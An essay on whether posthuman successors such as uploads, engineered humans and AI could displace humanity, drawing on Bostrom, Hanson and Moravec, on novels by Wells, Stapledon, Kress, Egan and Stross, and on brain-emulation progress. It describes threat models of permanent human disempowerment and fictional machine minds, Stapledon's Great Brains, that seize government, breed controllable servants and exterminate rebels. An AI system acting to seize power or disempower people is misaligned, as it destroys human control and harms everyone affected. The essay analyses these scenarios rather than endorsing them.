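# Whether posthuman successors could displace human beings: competition, value drift and survival

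## What it means for successors to displace humans

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any human now alive. None exists yet, but philosophers, economists, roboticists and novelists have spent more than a century and a half considering what would happen if such beings became common, and whether ordinary humans would keep their place beside them. The candidates include computer models of particular people's brains, people whose genes engineers have redesigned, and artificial intelligence (AI). Any of these could conceivably come to outnumber humans, own most of the world's wealth, or make the decisions that humans now make. A successor, as the term is used here, is a being that comes to hold the place humans now hold, and displacement is what humans lose to it. That loss may be of numbers, wealth, power or existence, and an argument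 about one kind of loss often proves nothing about the others.

### Posthumans and successors

The word "posthuman" has no settled meaning, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suspects that it confuses more often than it clarifies. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as an ear for music or a sense of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. A woman still in full vigour at 170 would qualify through her healthspan alone, even if her mind were quite ordinary.

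Someone can be posthuman by this definition without displacing anyone. The woman of 170 could live next door to ordinary people for as long as she liked. Successors also don't need exceptional ability to displace humans. A computer model of a mediocre bookkeeper would keep books no better than the bookkeeper did, but a billion copies of it would end bookkeeping as a human trade. The copies would probably still count as posthuman on Bostrom's definition, since software does not age. How many successors there are, how fast they multiply and what they want may matter more than how capable each of them is.

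James Hughes, a long-standing advocate of human enhancement, thinks any line between human and posthuman is arbitrary. Hughes (2026) points out in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* that fire, eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants all changed what human bodies can do without producing a new species with separate interests. He is right that the boundary is vague, but there can still be clear cases on both sides. The vagueness is a bigger problem for counting humans. If enhancement reaches everybody in small steps, there may be no date on which the human population starts to fall, and two observers of the same century could disagree about whether humans had disappeared.

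### How each kind of successor comes into being

An upload, also called a brain emulation or "em", is a working computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) outlines a procedure that begins with a frozen brain. Technicians slice it, scan the slices at high resolution, and use image-processing software to build a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. They then add computational models of how these elements work and run the resulting emulation on a large enough computer. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagined a gentler procedure in which the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon models the top layer of the brain, lets the patient switch between the model and the living tissue, and cuts the tissue away once the patient can feel no difference.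 It then repeats the process a fraction of a millimetre deeper until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine, after which the body dies.

Uploads reproduce by copying. Because a copy is identical to its original and needs no childhood, Nick Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. A human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes roughly fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. At one doubling a week, a single upload would have more than eight billion copies after 33 weeks, about as many as there are people on Earth. The practical limit is hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom observe that exact copying is fast and easy wherever there are computers to hold the copies, and that manufacturers can add computers quickly.

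Biologically engineered humans begin as embryos whose genes someone has chosen or altered. Investors already back a modest form of this. *Unnatural Selection* (Vesoulis, 2026) describes startups that aim to optimise embryos genetically, mostly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence. Engineered people would still go through pregnancy and adolescence, and would presumably have children at about the same pace as other people, so they could hardly outnumber the rest of humanity within a few years. Moravec thought they would be weak competitors because they would still be made of protein and their neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot". Hughes sees the gradual arrival of enhanced people as a safeguard, because they arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies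 can regulate, and they continue to vote, pay taxes and grieve for their parents.

An AI system is built and trained by people rather than copied from a particular human, but it can be duplicated as easily as an upload. A capable enough system can also design the next one, so its descendants may improve as well as multiply. An upload starts with a person's memories and attachments, whereas an AI system may start with neither. Hughes argues that machine minds could vary far more than the minds mammalian evolution has produced, and that only some of these machine minds would make tolerable fellow citizens.

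This difference in ancestry divides even the people who look forward to successors. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), a harsh critic of the futurist movements popular in Silicon Valley, reports that most of their adherents want posthumans to take over from the biological species, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of existing people. Many of them reject handing the world to separate machines. The distinction may not last, however. Moravec expected biotechnology and atomic-scale engineering to merge into one set of techniques, and uploads to rewrite themselves and trade memories until ancestry meant very little.

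### Two senses of "outcompeted"

When one kind of organism outcompetes another, the loser usually dies out. Bostrom applies this to future minds, with resources passing gradually from the original holders to more efficient rivals until the original holders have nothing left to live on. He distinguishes this from an outcome in which the losers might continue indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth steadily shrinks.

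Bostrom distinguished between a shrinking share and an absolute decline when he discussed what he calls eudaemonic agents, which are conscious and do worthwhile things for their own sake, competing with agents that only maximise their own spread. Eudaemonic agents can include uploads as well as humans, but the same distinction applies to humans and their successors. Suppose the human population stays at eight billion while a successor population of the same size doubles ten times. Humans then make up about one in a thousand of all persons, although their number has not fallen. Or suppose humans and successors start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while successor wealth grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years, humans are more than two and a half times as rich as they were but own only about 2 per cent of the total.

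Bostrom calls this outcome a disaster even if everyone's property stays safe, and he compares the fitness-maximisers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which others would have put to better use. He also doubts that the shrinking minority could keep its property from such powerful neighbours, which is a prediction about law and force. His complaint about wasted resources assumes that the resources would otherwise have gone to better use, so it is weaker where successors create wealth that would not otherwise have existed. Bostrom concedes something close to this later in the same paper, where he says that property-owning robots without feelings could reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of all resources and still, on balance, benefit them by enlarging the total. A falling share is therefore not a harm in itself, and how bad it is depends largely on what humans would otherwise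 have held and what the successors do with the rest.

Humans could be wealthy and numerous without holding power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. They add that this could happen while humans survive and prosper. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this definition if people can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement.

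### Violence, competition, law and conversion

Humans could suffer these losses in several ways. The most familiar is violence. Bostrom mentions a coup, or a long series of minor assaults, through which strong successors rob weaker agents.

Competition can displace people without any wrongdoing. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expects cheap copying to multiply uploads quickly, so that wages fall even as total wealth rises. In such a world, a translator who lives on her fees would lose her livelihood, though nobody had taken anything from her. A neighbour who owned shares in computer hardware might do very well.

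Displacement by law lies somewhere between robbery and trade. Bostrom has in mind successors who influence governments to pass legislation that unfairly favours them. For example, a parliament might tax all land at a rate that a computing centre can afford. People who could not pay would then legally lose their farms and houses.

Humans might also become posthuman by choice. Moravec's patient chooses the operation to avoid spending a long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. If everyone on Earth did the same, the biological population would fall to zero without a war, a bankruptcy or a hostile vote.

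The routes to displacement can overlap. If a translator uploads her mind because she can no longer afford to feed her body, her consent is similar to that of a bankrupt person who agrees to sell their house. Calling a conversion voluntary implies that staying human was a real option, but competition and the law may already have removed that option.

### Persons, population and values

"Will humanity survive?" can be a question about the individual people now alive, the human population, or human values. The human population is a biological line that continues as long as humans keep having human children. Human values are what people care about and try to bring about, and beings other than humans could hold them too. In the hypothetical cases below, some of these three survive and others don't.

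| Case | Persons now alive | Human population | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads willingly and lives much as before | Survive, if an upload is the same person | Lost | Survive |
| Everyone now alive dies of old age, and their children carry on in the same spirit | Lost | Survives | Survive |
| Medicine keeps everyone alive for a thousand years, after which nobody wants anything they want today | Survive, if a person can outlast so much change | Survives | Lost |
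| Humans live on as pensioners of AI systems that run everything else | Survive | Survives | Survive among the pensioners, with no influence elsewhere |
| Humans die out childless and leave the world to machines that care about the same things | Lost | Lost | Survive |

Only the population is lost in mass uploading, only the persons in ordinary mortality, and only the values in the thousand-year lives. The pensioners keep all three, but successors have still displaced them from power and from nearly all wealth. Two of the entries are conditional because philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive.

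This distinction helps test reassurances like Hans Moravec's. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would be a continuation of humanity and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. When children succeed their parents, individual people die, but the population and most of its values survive. Robots may replace the population as well, and its values would survive only if the robots had inherited them. Moravec's comparison assumes that they would, which is the part that most needs an argument.

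To Bostrom, it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. The catastrophe he fears is a rich and technically accomplished world that contains nobody whose welfare matters. Someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* as such will think this view gives too little weight to the survival of the species, and someone who mainly wants not to die will care first about whether individual people survive.

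### Where the question came from

On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Writing less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to humans as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote. He expected humans to live on under the machines as horses and dogs live under humans, well fed and on the whole kindly treated. He expected kindness because machines could not reproduce without human hands, so neither race could do without the other. The letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how ironic this is. Butler reworked the theme in "The Book of the Machines", part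 of his novel *Erewhon*, which Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man* dates to 1872.

A century and a quarter after Butler, Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, dropped the assumption that machines would keep needing humans. In passages reproduced on organism.earth, he predicts machines that handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, at which point human DNA "will find itself out of a job". He describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and is cheerful about it, because he regards the machines as the carriers of human culture. But Butler compared humans to horses, which are kept because they are useful, and machines that can reproduce without human help would need some other reason to keep humans.

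In a 2004 paper, Bostrom criticizes the "Panglossian" belief that evolution can be trusted to continue in good directions because it has led to minds and culture so far. He argues that the past record is weak evidence for this, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where things went well enough to produce observers. He then describes two possible futures in which intelligence and complexity keep growing, one without consciousness and the other without anything enjoyable. In his view, nobody has good grounds to rule out either future, but he does not predict them.

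The debate has since spread beyond academic journals. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further function. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took Musk to mean that digital beings should replace the human species. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

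## How successors replace humans in fiction

Since science fiction began, writers have imagined humans evolving into something no longer human, according to *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (2016), a philosophical paper in *European Review*. A novelist has to settle details that a philosopher can leave open, such as who grows the food, who makes the laws and what happens to people who refuse to change. Novels can therefore serve as thought experiments about displacement, though they are not forecasts.

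### Servants who become masters

In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a Victorian inventor called only the Time Traveller travels to the year 802,701. He meets the Eloi, a small, pretty and childlike people who eat fruit, play and do no work. The pale, large-eyed Morlocks live beneath them in tunnels full of machinery. Both species descend from present-day humans, and the Traveller finds no other human descendants. Neither seems posthuman in Bostrom's sense, since both have lost more abilities than they have gained.

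In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Traveller develops a theory of how humanity split into two species. Victorian industry was already moving into underground railways and workrooms, while the rich were closing the countryside to everyone else, including, by his estimate, perhaps half of the prettier land around London. The rich also spent longer on their education, which made marriages between the classes rarer, and such marriages had helped keep humanity a single species. Once the workers lived underground, they would have to pay rent for ventilation, and those who refused would starve or suffocate. The miserable and rebellious would die, and the survivors would grow used to the dark. In his account, nobody sets out to create a second species; it arises through selection, the spread of traits because their bearers leave more descendants or gain more resources.

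In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the workers' descendants, the Morlocks, eventually gain power over the Eloi. Perfect security has made the Eloi small, weak and dim, because nothing in their lives calls for strength or intelligence. The Morlocks still make the Eloi's clothes, which the Traveller puts down to an old habit of service, but they also eat the Eloi. He supposes that the Morlocks ran short of other food long ago, and he concludes that the Eloi are now "mere fatted cattle". He sees no Morlock government, but the Morlocks hardly need one to control the Eloi, who can't defend themselves.

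The owners in this theory wanted comfort and beauty, and the Eloi have plenty of both. But when an Eloi named Weena begins to drown in a shallow river, none of her companions tries to save her. Most Victorians would have been appalled. The companions' indifference is an example of value drift, a change in what a lineage of agents wants that its earlier members would not endorse. The drift is incomplete, since Weena thanks the Traveller with a garland of flowers after he pulls her out.

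Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen successive human species over two billion years. Present-day humans are the First Men, and their successors play little part in their downfall. Rioters at a mine accidentally set off an explosion that only thirty-five people survive, and the Second Men evolve from the survivors' descendants. Deliberate replacement begins with the Third Men, who are gifted at breeding and redesigning living things. One faction wants to make a super-brain. Its first near-success, a brain twelve feet across, goes mad and dies after four years.

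Four centuries later the same faction succeeds in making the first of Stapledon's Great Brains, which fills a concrete turret forty feet wide and has an electric pump for a heart. He has boundless curiosity and loves making things, but he is incapable of fear, anger or tenderness. He ignores politics at first, then begins to enjoy solving social problems. People come to rely on his advice, and he becomes "autocrat of the state". He governs using an accurate psychology of behaviour, much as a skilled handler manages animals. The scholars who once taught him become his clerks and errand-boys, and they hide from the public that they no longer understand the work they do for him.

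After three thousand years the first Great Brain makes some ten thousand others like himself. The Third Men farm, manufacture and fetch for them, and Stapledon writes that this descent into servitude happened "slowly, imperceptibly". The Third Men lose power, but their numbers do not fall, and for a long time their masters treat them justly. The Eloi's ancestors handed over physical work, whereas the Third Men hand over the work of governing. In both cases the arrangement suits everyone who has a say in it, and the danger appears only when their descendants can no longer take the work back.

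### Extermination and planned succession

The Great Brains turn violent when their research stalls. They plan to multiply a thousandfold, which means more work and less pleasure for the Third Men. They also order the slaughter of all useless animals and reserve the art of shaping living things for themselves. Most of the Third Men refuse. Their masters can't move, so the rebels can attack them simply by cutting the power cables or stopping food deliveries, and some of the Great Brains starve.

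The Great Brains win because they have secretly bred a docile variety of Third Men whose will they can control from a distance. They arm this variety, and within a few months it destroys all the other Third Men except a few caged specimens. The loyal servants discover too late that they helped produce their own replacements. The Great Brains need the Third Men as Samuel Butler's machines needed humans, but this protects the Third Men only until the Great Brains find another source of labour. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers also rise up and kill every human but one.

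Victory doesn't help the Great Brains with their research. By experimenting on their captives, they learn that ordinary people see the value of love, art and bodily activity as clearly as the Brains see the value of knowledge. They decide that their blindness to these values is a worse handicap than any limit on their intelligence, and that they can't cure it without bodies. So they design successors who will have what they lack, which Stapledon compares to a blind race inventing eyes. The resulting Fifth Men are giants capable of humour, tenderness and altruistic love. The Brains limit the Fifth Men's lifespan to about three thousand years so that they will never mistake themselves for the final form of life.

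The Great Brains endorse this change of values in advance, so it is not drift, at least to begin with. But although they approved the design, they can't understand the Fifth Men, try to tyrannise them, and die in the war that follows. The Fifth Men lose so many of their people that civilization collapses and they have to rebuild it from the foundations.

When the Fifth Men have rebuilt it, their values change again. In a passage from *Last and First Men (4)* (2026), an instalment of HILOBROW's online serialisation of the novel, they keep humanity's old aims and realise them better than ever. But those aims gradually become subordinate to new ones, which are as far beyond present-day readers as human ideals are beyond apes. This may comfort someone who fears that successors will abandon human values and only wants those values to survive, but it may not comfort someone who also wants them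 to keep taking priority.

Some of Stapledon's later species deliberately create their successors. The Eighth Men, who live on Venus, learn that the inner solar system is about to be destroyed and design the Ninth Men to live on Neptune. Neptune is too harsh for the Ninth Men, whose descendants sink into savagery and then become animals. The Sixteenth Men create the Seventeenth because they have achieved everything separate brains can achieve.

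### Resentment and exclusion by law

In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* (1993), the successors begin as a small minority called the Sleepless, whose parents had them genetically altered so that they never need to sleep. They have 50 percent more waking hours than other people, and are also more intelligent and cheerful. An autopsy on a seventeen-year-old who died in a road accident then reveals that their organs don't age.

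In Kress's story, ordinary people, called Sleepers, control the institutions and use them against the Sleepless. Olympic officials bar a Sleepless athlete because no rival could match her sixteen-hour training days. Some cities forbid the Sleepless to run 24-hour shops. Prisoners murder Tony Indivino, a Sleepless activist who had predicted such treatment. Many of the Sleepless withdraw to a guarded community called Sanctuary, which later moves into orbit. Bostrom worries that successors might persuade governments to favour them unfairly. In Kress's story, the law instead works against the successors and drives them into a bloc with its own grievances.

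It also fails to preserve the Sleepers' position. By the 2070s, most Americans live in comfortable leisure with little education, a smaller class of professionals administers the country, and the Sleepless produce most of its inventions. The Sleepers have lost their lead in science and much of their share of wealth, but they are still numerous and able to vote. In 2091, politicians propose a tax that would take 92 per cent of Sanctuary's income, and Sanctuary responds by declaring independence. It backs the declaration with a lethal biological weapon that its agents have already hidden in several American cities.

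The Superbrights, a younger generation whom Sanctuary engineered to think three or four times as fast as other Sleepless, end the standoff. Sanctuary's leaders had begun to fear them too. This suggests that successors may be as anxious about their own replacement as ordinary humans are, and that displacement need not stop after one round.

The book's title comes from Indivino's question about what productive people owe to beggars who can offer nothing in return. Many of the Sleepless hold that they owe nothing, because they believe that dignity comes from achievement and that society rests on contracts. The gene alteration doesn't force this view on them, since Leisha Camden, a Sleepless lawyer and the novel's main character, gives it up after her unaltered twin sister rescues an abused Sleepless child. She concludes that people depend on one another in ways too indirect for a contract to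 record, and that today's beggar may save someone tomorrow. Kress attributes the difference between Leisha and Sanctuary's leaders to experience and fear, so engineers who got the genes right could still create successors whose values they disliked.

### Conversion and the people who decline it

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) is set in a future where most people are no longer biological. According to the synopsis on Egan's website, most life in the solar system in 2975 resides in "polises", which are networks of computers. Kirkus Reviews describes flesh-and-blood humans as rare survivors in enclaves on the Earth's surface. Biological humans, or "fleshers", began to upload in the late twenty-first century, and many of the software "citizens" descend from these uploads. Other minds live in robot bodies, mostly among the asteroids, and appear to have agreed long ago to leave Earth to the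 fleshers.

The fleshers are no longer a single kind of human. Some keep the original genome, many have altered theirs, and one group has bred out speech in search of a simpler life. They differ so much that they can't sustain a worldwide civilization. People called Bridgers modify their own minds to form a chain of intermediates between groups that couldn't otherwise understand each other. This variety makes it hard to count the remaining humans.

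In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, citizens are software minds living in communities called polises, and fleshers are biological humans. Citizens do not govern the fleshers, but they can think about 800 times as fast. This difference matters when astronomers discover that a gamma-ray burst from two colliding neutron stars will strike Earth within four days. Two citizens borrow robot bodies and travel to a flesher conference to urge people to shelter or upload. Many fleshers suspect a trick to force them into the polises, and a good number wait too long. The burst destroys the atmosphere. Afterwards the citizens search for survivors and offer to upload them before they starve or suffocate.

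The citizens never attack anyone, and they make some effort to save the people they have displaced, but by the end almost nobody on Earth remains in biological form. Because of the neutron stars, a flesher who had refused to upload for decades now has to choose between uploading and dying.

Egan's citizens can also change their values very quickly by installing an "outlook", a set of beliefs that reinforces itself once it is running. Inoshiro, one of the citizens who tried to warn the fleshers, adopts an outlook out of distress at their deaths. It removes all concern for the physical world and any wish to reverse the decision. Inoshiro chooses this change and makes it in a single step, whereas a similar change in *The Time Machine*, in which people stop caring about their neighbours, takes hundreds of thousands of years.

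In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) uses Egan's novel *Diaspora* to argue that advanced civilizations may not want to expand at all. Uploads like Egan's have no genes to pass on, no biological rivals and no territory to defend, so he thinks the drives that made humans colonise the Earth would fade. Such successors would have little reason to crowd humans out. But the argument covers only biological motives. Egan's citizens still need hardware and energy, and a polis that copied itself without limit could take more and more of both. Most of them regard such growth as childish, but that restraint comes from the culture Egan gave them, and the absence of genes does not guarantee it.

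### An economy that human minds cannot join

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) depicts much less restraint. Each chapter moves forward about a decade, and many include a bulletin on the state of the solar system. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, an online essay, collects these bulletins. In the second decade of this century, each day's newborn babies add as much processing power to the world as each day's new microchips. Two decades later, machines have about 100,000 times the processing power of all human brains together. The human population is then near its peak of nine billion, so humans have lost almost all their share of the world's thinking without declining in number.

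Most people join in at first. By the fifth decade, eight out of ten have extended their minds with software, and the rest live in gated communities and hill forts. Machines have already dismantled Mercury to build computers and will soon do the same to Venus. Then a collection of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0 makes capitalism obsolete. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) explains why people can't just learn to use it. Some upload themselves and run many copies at once, but the copies still have human minds and can't compete. The character Sirhan says that retraining for the new economy is as hard as retraining as a seagull.

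A person can take full part in Economics 2.0 only by accepting extensions that replace the continuous thread of consciousness with a log of bids and requests among software agents. Sirhan doesn't regard the result as a conscious human being in any recognisable sense. People can therefore keep their place in the economy only by giving up the minds they had. For this reason, Marszalski calls joining suicidal from a traditional human point of view, and connects it with Bostrom's fear that future competition may leave no room for human-like minds.

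In Marszalski's account, power comes from owning and running the important machinery, and no one has to overthrow a human government. Eleven billion humans are still alive in the 2070s, but they have become bystanders, and the values that once gave the economy its purpose no longer influence what it produces.

### What the stories have in common

| Work | What humans lose | How long it takes | Hostility from successors | Who is left |
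|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Time Machine* | Their existence as one species | Thousands of generations | Morlocks prey on Eloi | Two descendant species |
| *Last and First Men* (Third Men) | Power, then existence | Thousands of years, then months | Extermination after a revolt | A docile variety and caged specimens |
| *Beggars in Spain* | Their lead in science and wealth | Less than a century | Threats, after persecution | Nearly everyone |
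| *Diaspora* | Numbers, then a habitable Earth | About nine centuries, then days | None | A few survivors, most of whom must upload |
| *Accelerando* | Their economic role | Several decades | Little or none | Billions of bystanders |

Displacement is gradual in all five stories, though in two it ends abruptly. The Third Men had been servants for thousands of years before the Great Brains killed them, and uploading had reduced the fleshers to a small minority before the gamma rays came. The slow part is easy to underrate because it takes up fewer pages than the fighting. Stapledon's narrator warns readers that human history has been more like a sluggish river than a mountain torrent, and that events only seem fast because the narrative moves quickly.

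Dependence is more common than conquest in these stories. The Eloi depend on the Morlocks for clothing, the Third Men on the Great Brains for government, and Kress's Sleepers on the Sleepless for inventions. Dependence is not always fatal. The Sleepers fare fairly well and keep their votes and their power to tax, while the Eloi have no comparable means of bargaining.

Hostility seems to matter less than one might expect. Egan's citizens are helpful, and Stross's economy excludes people simply because they are slow. In Kress's novel, much of the early hostility comes from ordinary humans. If these stories are coherent, showing that successors would bear us no ill will does not show that we would keep our place among them.

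### What fiction is evidence for

The main thing a story can establish is that a scenario is coherent. *Diaspora* is a counterexample to the claim that humans could lose the Earth only to an enemy, unless someone can find a contradiction in it. This is modest but useful, since people often dismiss a future as inconceivable when they haven't tried to imagine it in detail.

Readers can easily overestimate how coherent a novel is, because they may never notice errors that don't spoil the story. Egan's own website lists errors in *Diaspora*, including a planet whose life uses only heavy isotopes. He admits that the book ignores the difficulty of creating such life, and that replacing all ordinary water with heavy water would kill most organisms on Earth. Ćirković thinks the novel's gamma-ray catastrophe is astrophysically impossible. In *Accelerando*, the same bulletin puts machines' processing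 power at both 100,000 and 10,000 times that of human brains.

Wells includes a similar caution in *The Time Machine*. The Traveller first thinks the Eloi are the heirs of an automated civilization, then an aristocracy with servants underground, and finally livestock. Each theory fits what he has seen so far, but he later finds evidence against the first two. He tells his listeners that his explanation of how humanity split into Eloi and Morlocks "may be absolutely wrong", although he still thinks it the most plausible.

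Fiction can also show what people would lose. Sirhan's log of bids and requests conveys the difference between a productive mind and a conscious one more vividly than a definition could. But sympathy is an unreliable guide to value. The Traveller pities the Eloi because they still look human, while the Morlocks disgust him, though they are equally human by descent and do all the work. Readers tend to share his reaction, but it is little evidence of which species has more in its life worth preserving.

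A novel provides almost no evidence of how likely its future is. Stapledon insists in his preface that his book is myth rather than prophecy, and that he has picked one thread from "many equally valid possibilities". Adding detail makes an imagined future feel more believable but also makes it less likely, because each detail could be wrong. If a story depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

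Novelists also choose their futures for reasons unrelated to probability. A plot needs conflict, and centuries of friendly coexistence would provide little. Stapledon admits that he imagined humanity destroying itself "for aesthetic purposes", and Ćirković regards Egan's gamma-ray burst as mainly a dramatic device. Anyone who judged the danger from successors by counting novels would therefore probably overestimate it.

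Novelists need characters whom readers can understand, and a successor whose thoughts no human could follow makes a poor protagonist. They therefore tend to keep recognisable people near the centre of events, perhaps long after such people would have ceased to matter. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* raises this point about Stross. The essay praises him for not writing to achieve a political outcome, but adds that trying to tell a good, human-comprehensible story brings its own bias. It judges *Accelerando* more optimistic than seems realistic, whereas Marszalski calls the novel dystopian. Both could be right, because Marszalski compares Stross's future with what humans want and the essay compares it with what its writer expects.

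An author can avoid one of these biases and keep the other. De Abaitua observes in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* that Stapledon's *Last and First Men* has few significant characters and that its plot is a succession of civilizations rising and falling. This left Stapledon free to describe minds that no reader could identify with, but he still thought that an adequate myth needed room for tragedy.

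Five novelists imagine similar routes to displacement, but this is weak evidence that those routes are likely, because the novelists did not work independently. Marszalski finds that Stross's future matches key predictions by Bostrom and by the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two of whom were already well known for such ideas when Stross began writing. Dramatising a prediction lets readers examine it closely but does not make it more probable.

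## How close uploads and engineered successors are

How much successors care about humans may depend on whether uploads or engineered successors come first. As of late 2026, the largest nervous system mapped in full is a fruit fly's, and models based on such maps reproduce only a few of the fly's behaviours. AI systems, meanwhile, already write software and hold conversations.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

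*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any method, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An upload has to be an emulation because people's future behaviour depends on far more than they have written down.

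The steps for making an upload are still roughly those that Bostrom outlined in 2004, although laboratories now preserve the brain with chemicals instead of freezing it. They cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and photograph these with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a wiring map called a connectome. Modellers then tune their equations for each type of cell against recordings from living brains, and run the model with a real or simulated body. Nobody has a method like Moravec's, in which the patient stays awake.

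The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates scanning, which records the state of one brain, from the largely independent problem of turning that record into a working emulation. Researchers could solve much of the second problem using animals. But they would have to scan each person separately, so very few uploads might follow the first until scanning became cheap.

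### The largest brains mapped and simulated

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Notable simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | 136 neurons driving a crawling body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 3,000 neurons that control eye position |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | About 127,000 neurons, covering most of the brain |
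| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 16,000 cells | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

The Janelia research campus, Google and other partners made the fruit-fly map, which covers a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents it. The mouse map covers about 0.2 per cent of the brain but contains about 523 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. By January 2025, proofreaders had cleaned up just over 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

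The human sample came from a patient's epilepsy surgery and was about a millionth of a brain. Expert reviewers needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At that pace, a whole brain would take about 150 million working years. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on automation, which is improving quickly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map would cost $7–21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer AI methods have cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

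*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping a brain will cost around $1 per neuron by 2030, down from about $16,000 in 1986. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost close to $100 billion. Finishing within a decade would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes working in parallel. A rich enough project could overcome these financial and industrial obstacles without new physics.

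The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor guide to progress. In work that Zanichelli and colleagues review, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the wiring from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across. An average cube holds nearly two million neurons, so the model could not have anyone's memories, even though it has as many neurons as a person.

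### What a wiring map leaves out

The best evidence that wiring alone explains a lot comes from a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They gave every neuron the same properties, set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and scaled all the connections by a single adjustable number. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model's predictions were right in 91 per cent of 164 experimental tests, which mostly concerned feeding and grooming.

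This is impressive for such a crude model, but the tests covered circuits that biologists already understood well. The model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those in a living fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes that a connectome lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules involved, including the receptors that determine how a cell responds to a signal.

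Experiments on roundworms suggest that these omissions matter. Biologists used light to activate individual neurons and measured how signals spread between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, partly because some chemical messengers travel outside the synapses. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986 but still cannot emulate its full behaviour.

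Uploading a person requires modelling that individual's brain, not just a typical human brain. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and nobody yet knows how much this affects their behaviour. In mammals, much of the brain's function depends on learning, so differences between individuals probably matter more. Biologists could in principle measure how each neuron behaves before preserving the brain, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think such recordings will probably never be possible in humans. Anyone building a human upload would therefore have to infer the behaviour of billions of cells from their structure and chemistry, which neuroscientists cannot yet do reliably even for a fly.

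### The fly that was supposedly uploaded

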